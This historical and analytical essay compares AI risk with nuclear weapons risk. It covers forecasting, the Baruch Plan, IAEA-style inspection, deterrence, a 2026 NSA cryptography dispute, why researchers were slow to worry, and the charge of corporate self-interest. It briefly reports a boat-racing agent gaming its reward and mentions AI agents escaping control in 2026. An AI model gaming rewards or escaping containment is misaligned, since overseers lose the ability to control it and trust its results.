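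Superforecasters did badly at predicting AI progress, although their good record on political and economic questions over a year or two is a reason to prefer their figures. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI systems would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

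This matters because the superforecasters' ranking for catastrophe was close enough that doubling their estimate for AI would have put it above nuclear weapons. When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%. If their estimate for catastrophe rose by even half as much, AI would rank first for both catastrophe and extinction. But when the institute compared the short-term forecasts with what had happened, it found no clear relation between accuracy and views on long-term risk, so the superforecasters' mistaken forecasts about mathematics do not establish that the more worried people were right.

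Ord's ratio of 100 is so much larger partly because he was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which, as he defines it, includes an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent tyranny. A machine takeover that killed nobody would count under his definition, but not as a catastrophe or an extinction in the tournament. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* criticizes Ord for not making clear whether "unaligned" AI covered deliberate misuse or a gradual surrender of power to machines.

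Ord wrote that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his AI figure were three times too high and his nuclear figure three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous. By 2024 he thought that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a likely new arms race had raised the nuclear risk, and that the changes in AI were mixed. But he explained in *The Precipice Revisited* that he had not rated nuclear war higher because there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction.

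The ranking may matter less than it seems for deciding where to spend money. Both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share of an imaginary extra $10,000 for reducing such risks. When the institute later asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. They presumably thought that nuclear weapons were the larger problem but that AI had received less attention than it deserved.

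### The Baruch Plan and the inspectors

The first attempt to control the bomb was more radical than anything governments have seriously considered for AI. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded in March 1946 that inspections alone would fail, because countries running uranium mines and enrichment plants for peaceful purposes could switch to making bombs. The committee wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous step, starting with the mines. If a country then opened a mine of its own, everyone would know it was cheating.

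Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this to the United Nations in June. He added a proposal that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. At the end of the year, ten countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

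People who doubt that the United States and China will agree to limit AI can point to the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946, when the United States would not give up its nuclear lead first and the Soviet Union would not accept being frozen in second place. At the time, only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was already racing to build one. AI's leading developers are closer together, so a freeze would put the follower at less of a disadvantage, which could make agreement easier. But there are also many more developers, most of them companies, which could make it harder. Governments did later agree to limit nuclear tests and missiles, once satellites and seismometers let each side check on the other.

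The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model that OpenAI's founders and Guterres chose, was a more modest institution. It began work in 1957 and gained most of its importance from the non-proliferation treaty of 1970. Its inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras so that a country cannot secretly divert enough for a bomb. For plutonium, the threshold is eight kilograms.

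An agency for AI could count chips and measure the electricity going into data centres, but from outside it would struggle to tell whether the chips were training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to look at the software, and companies would worry about revealing their secrets. METR's experience at Anthropic, which removed much of the evidence from its report, suggests that inspection is difficult even when a company is willing.

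The atomic agency has also failed at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme despite inspections in the 1980s, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and built a bomb. More importantly, the treaty allowed five countries to keep their weapons, and the agency does not police their arsenals. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect everybody except the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI. This arrangement is a good way to stop smaller countries from joining a dangerous race, but it offers little help with the race already under way.

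### Deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the opposite assumption, that rivals will not trust one another. During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The paper predicts a similar standoff over AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival might lose control of the machine, or might keep control and use it. It would therefore disable the project first, by sabotage, a cyberattack or, if necessary, bombing the data centres. Because every government could expect this, none would try to race ahead.

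The plan's advantages are that it does not require trust and that it gives each side a reason to let the other see what it is doing. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, which is hard to miss, while this plan threatens an attack to prevent something that may be invisible. Governments would have to decide what level of AI capability justified an attack, and judge from intelligence reports whether a rival had reached it. Attacking unnecessarily or failing to attack in time could be disastrous.

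*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that enforcing such a regime could itself cause nuclear escalation. It warns of the danger that somebody "doesn't get the word", echoing President Kennedy's remark when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. It also says deterrence is likely to be temporary, because better chips and methods will let people build the same systems with less equipment, leaving fewer large targets. It adds that a government might police its rivals with AI systems designed to favour its own side, which could make power-seeking AI more likely.

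The same work concedes that deterrence could buy time to solve the technical problems of control, and that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. It leaves open which risk is greater. This seems right, because nobody has tried deterrence or an unrestrained race for long enough to know.

### The cryptography dispute

Nuclear control also relied on secrecy. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thought of it. A dispute in December 2026 raised the question of whether some discoveries made with AI need similar restrictions.

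The New York Times reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. Two days later the companies announced that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat, and the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

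VandeHei (2026) added in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had also made progress, though less. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei also reported that the government had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", but thought the handling of encryption was smart. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and denied that it was slowing AI.

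As in the 1940s, a few laboratories hold knowledge that could do great harm, and a rival may be trying to steal it. Nuclear secrecy did not last long, since Soviet spies had the design of the plutonium bomb by 1945. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

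The parallel is weaker when it comes to secrecy. Keeping a bomb design secret leaves ordinary people no worse off, but keeping a flaw in encryption secret leaves everyone who relies on it exposed to whoever finds it next. People can also replace flawed encryption, whereas there was never a similar remedy for the bomb. The NSA published a warning and instructions for replacing the encryption, and could do so without revealing the flaw. But breaking codes is also part of the agency's job, so outsiders have reason to wonder whether it will always warn them.

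It is also unclear whether every company paused. During the Cold War, a country that promised to stop testing bombs underground knew that others were listening with seismometers. But if a company promises to stop training AI and carries on with computers it already owns, no instrument outside the building would detect it.

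## Why the field was slow to respond

Seventy-two years passed between Turing's 1951 broadcast and the 2023 statement in which the heads of three leading laboratories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. People usually explain the delay in one of four ways: the machines were too weak to worry about, researchers feared for their funding and reputations, the subject sounded like science fiction, or researchers expected AI itself to solve the problem. Concern should have risen and fallen at different times depending on which reason mattered most, so its actual timing can help to choose between them.

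### Weak machines

For most of this period no AI program was dangerous, and researchers who wanted to study the problem had almost nothing to experiment on. Few computers were networked, so switching off a misbehaving machine looked like a better safeguard than it does now.

But if researchers judged the danger by how soon they expected intelligent machines, the most optimistic ones should have worried most. Good fits this pattern, but the Dartmouth proposers hoped for a significant advance in a single summer and did not propose any work on control. Michie's poll partly supports the explanation, because the typical researcher in 1972 thought human-level machines were about fifty years away, but it does not explain why the optimists were so calm.

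The field's slow response is easier to explain if people react to machines they have used rather than to machines they have forecast. The advances of 2012 are a good test of this. That year a neural network built by Hinton and two students won the main image-recognition contest. With five guesses per picture, it was wrong about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

David Krueger, now an AI safety researcher, was watching Hinton's online course at about that time. In a 2026 memoir, he recalled that he had thought human-level AI was at least a century away. After seeing a network in the course write rambling, mostly incoherent text one letter at a time, he cut his estimate to a couple of decades in an afternoon. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where Bengio was one of his supervisors. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons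 not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about the risk. He found that most of them had not really thought about it.

Krueger's colleagues knew the results of 2012 at least as well as he did, so the evidence alone was not enough to make someone worry. They also had a reasonable case for not worrying, because a network that labels photographs cannot plan, hold a conversation or write software. The models that companies released from late 2022 could do all of these to some degree, and anyone could try them at home. The limits of earlier systems can therefore explain why opinion changed after 2022 and not after 2012, if people were alarmed by the range of things one system could do.

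### Funding, reputation and science fiction

Fear for their funding seems not to explain why researchers kept quiet, because they did not speak more freely when money was plentiful. Fredkin and Michie raised the danger in the 1970s, when money was tight, although Powell thinks the pressure made Michie more defensive. During the expert-systems boom of the early 1980s, the computer scientists who organised against a catastrophe were worried about nuclear war rather than AI. After 2012, technology companies competed to hire neural-network researchers, but the leaders of that field mostly dismissed the danger.

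Reputation better explains the slow response in that decade. Krueger remembers colleagues calling him crazy and accusing him of fear-mongering. Neural networks had been unfashionable for years, and he thinks that when they began to succeed, their champions did not want to hear that this success might be a bad thing. Bengio wrote in 2023 that researchers found such risks hard to accept because doing so meant questioning the value of their own work. His account carries some weight because he was describing his own earlier reaction.

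By about 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. Krueger would tell a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and the stranger would say "That's cool" and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs they would rather not hear about. If people stayed uninterested after the ridicule faded, fear of ridicule cannot fully explain the field's slow response.

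The link with science fiction gave people an easy reason to dismiss the subject. Krueger recalls Bengio saying, around the time Bostrom's book came out, that people worried because they "read too much science fiction". Others dismissed Bostrom because he was a philosopher. That does not explain why the field didn't listen to its own researchers, such as Turing, Good and Minsky, or Russell, who began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. Krueger's colleagues discounted Russell too, because they associated him with an older kind of AI. They seem to have decided first that the idea was silly, and then found reasons to dismiss each person who held it.

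Hinton and Bengio were harder to discount, and their change of mind in 2023 probably made it easier for others to speak. This does not explain why the two men changed their minds.

### Leaving it to the machines

McCarthy thought that people could ask an intelligent machine for advice about policy, and Good considered asking one to solve ethics. This hope explains McCarthy's patience well, but there is little sign that it explains the field's. If it had kept researchers calm, they should have become calmer as AI became more useful for research, but they became less calm. The team OpenAI set up in 2023 to control very intelligent machines planned to build an automated researcher to do much of the work, and its leaders still thought the problem urgent.

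A related mistake may have mattered more. Early researchers often imagined that an intelligent machine would take an order in English and carry it out. A sensible person given an order also understands what the speaker would not want, and does so with such ease that the skill is hard to notice. Anyone who took this skill for granted would have had trouble seeing what Wiener was worried about.

The problem became easier to see once machines learned by trial and error. In 2016 OpenAI produced a harmless version of Wiener's war game when it trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The designers assumed that a high-scoring boat would also finish the race, but the program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, and it still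 scored about 20% more than human players.

The same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (first author Dario Amodei, then at Google) described failures of this kind as ordinary research problems, which students could now work on without mentioning human extinction.

### Two changes of opinion

The AI Impacts surveys help to date the turn, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the second survey and the third.

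| Survey | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 2061 | 48% |
| Summer 2022 | 5% | 2060 | 69% |
| Autumn 2023 | 5% | 2047 | 70% |

Almost all of the growth in support for safety research came before ChatGPT, and almost all of the change in the expected date came after it. Researchers seem to have changed their minds twice, first coming to see safety as a respectable subject and later as an urgent one.

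The first change is consistent with the decline of ridicule and the arrival of problems that people could study. More capable AI may also have contributed, since OpenAI's GPT-3 impressed many researchers when it appeared in 2020. The survey's broad definition of safety research included work on making programs easier to understand, so respondents who wanted more of it may not have been thinking about extinction.

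Better machines are the best explanation for the second change, and Bengio's case is the clearest evidence because he heard much the same arguments before and after. In early 2015 he sent his research group an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger objected, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. At some point in these arguments, Bengio said that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. According to Krueger, Bengio soon went from calling the worry nonsense to thinking it was good for a few people to study it. But he did not redirect his own work until 2023, after seeing what the new models could do.

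This is Krueger's account of an argument he believes he won, so it may be unfair to the other side, but Bengio agrees with him on the main point. Arguments partly convinced Bengio, but he was not fully convinced until there were working machines.

### Advocacy and philanthropy

Some people give more of the credit, or blame, to organisation. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how several overlapping groups merged into one community. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Others studied existential risk or the interests of future generations. The paper identifies four activities that held the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes. People who learned the arguments online could get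 career advice, then a grant, and then a job in a company, university or government, where they introduced the arguments to others.

Funding arrived at about the right time to help explain the first change of opinion. In January 2015, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. The following year Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, gave more than $5 million to help Russell start a research centre at Berkeley. Michie had the idea, a few interested colleagues and a publication in *Nature*, but his project ended without a grant, so steady funding may largely explain why the later effort lasted.

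Ahmed and colleagues worry about a community whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. If the same circle pays for the research, makes the forecasts and awards the prizes, its members can mistake agreement among themselves for evidence. This is a good reason to be careful with figures like those from the forecasting tournament, where many of the experts had ties to effective altruism. It is less of a problem for the surveys of conference authors, whose median estimate was already 5% in 2016, when the funding had only just begun.

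Advocates can also keep an idea under discussion even when they can't make people believe it. Krueger says he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Organisers like him chose its wording and gathered the signatures, but it is hard to imagine Hinton or Bengio signing such a statement in 2015, however well organised the effort.

### The charge of self-interest

A more hostile explanation is that warnings about AI serve the companies' commercial interests. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, made this charge on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei called for a slowdown. He told Reuters that the American companies wanted to stay in first place by getting everyone behind them to slow down, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel*, a Norwegian report. He did not dismiss the risks altogether, since he also urged France and Europe to speed up so that they could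 control any risks, the Cyprus News Agency reported.

Several Europeans agreed with him. Xinhua's *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026) quotes an executive of the Swiss company Proton, who called the proposal pure self-interest and said the Americans wanted to keep the market dependent on their services. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German AI company, objected that artificial thresholds would separate the big companies from newcomers and discourage innovation. The most useful criticism came from Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at Darmstadt, who said that letting a few companies define "dangerous AI" and pick their own inspectors was not real regulation. His objection would hold even if the companies were sincere.

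The critics have interests too. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and Lescure was defending a country whose leading AI company, Mistral, is trying to catch up with the Americans. In June, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing of fear" and said they wanted regulation to stop rivals from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). By late September he was calling the American debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he expected Mistral's next model to close much of the gap and had no plans to slow down.

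Mensch's two complaints are hard to reconcile. If his rivals were negligent because their agents got out of control, they had something real to fear. Mensch himself said that agents with many tools can "do things that you do not expect". He and Amodei disagree mostly about whether good containment and monitoring would be enough.

Warnings about AI predate the companies that some people think invented the alarm. Turing, Wiener and Good had nothing to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he and his co-founders announced OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", which implicitly ranked it above nuclear war. Hinton left Google before he spoke freely, and Bengio runs a non-profit. In September 2026, according to Teknisk Ukeblad, Bengio called the control of AI an international challenge like that of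 nuclear weapons, and Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by 2040 did not seem an unreasonable estimate. The same article quotes Emily Bender, who sees the companies' talk of catastrophe as part of a pattern of unfounded claims about power. Her criticism of the companies applies less easily to Hinton and Bengio.

Most of the richest technology companies also took the opposite view. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. But Nvidia sells chips to everyone and gains nothing from a rule that protects the leading laboratories, so Huang's optimism does not show that Amodei's alarm is unprofitable.

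California's vetoed 2024 bill is a better test. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leaders and spared most small rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Companies that wanted regulation mainly to hurt their competitors would hardly have opposed a bill that mainly burdened them. But they may want rules they helped write, which is closer to what Kersting fears.

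Commercial pressure seems to have made executives quieter about the danger for some years. By late 2023 Altman was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future did not mention extinction. He and other executives sounded alarmed again in 2026, after the escapes. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already called for a collective slowdown in July, about six weeks before Amodei did, according to *Plus de 1 200 salariés d'OpenAI, Google et Anthropic veulent ralentir l'IA* (Boero, 2026). Many of them presumably own shares, but a company is unlikely to carry out a secret plan through a staff campaign.

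David Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic". He is probably right, but a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Competition lawyers face the same difficulty, because an agreement to hold back a dangerous product can look exactly like an agreement to hold back competition. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reports that American specialists feared a joint slowdown would be an illegal agreement between rivals. Outsiders can deal with this without knowing what Amodei really wants, by having someone other than the companies set the limits and choose the inspectors.

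### Old arguments and new machines

The long history of the warnings helps to answer the charge of self-interest, but it raises another objection. In the 1860s Samuel Butler imagined machines supplanting people, and in 1959 Good described the intelligence explosion, but neither knew anything about modern neural networks. The objection is that if the case for worry was already complete, it cannot depend on the technical details of today's systems, and people who say it does are presenting an old intuition about mechanical minds as a technical argument.

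H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, almost 25 years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. Nobody concludes from this that the physicists at Los Alamos were relying on Wells. An old argument can show that something is possible, and later evidence can make it more or less likely. Most of what novelists imagined in 1914 never happened, so the fact that a prediction was made early is not evidence that it is right.

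Evidence can also make a danger seem nearer without making it seem worse. Suppose a researcher thinks that machines cleverer than people would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if anyone built them. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that they will be built within twenty years, the risk over that period is 2%. If she sees new models and raises that 20% to 80%, the risk rises to 8%, even though she has not changed her mind about Good or Wiener. Something like this may have happened in the surveys. Respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, so their estimate of the risk could stay at 5% while the expected date moved thirteen years closer.

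The objection is stronger against people who are nearly certain of disaster. Butler's or Turing's reasoning cannot justify a 95% chance of disaster, so most of that confidence must come from elsewhere. If it comes from how neural networks work, it should change with what researchers learn about them, and some of what they have learned is encouraging. Language models usually understand what people mean by a request, which the early writers had little reason to expect. Training agents by trial and error on long tasks has been less reassuring. Someone who was almost certain of disaster before both developments and is exactly as certain now is probably not relying on the technical evidence.
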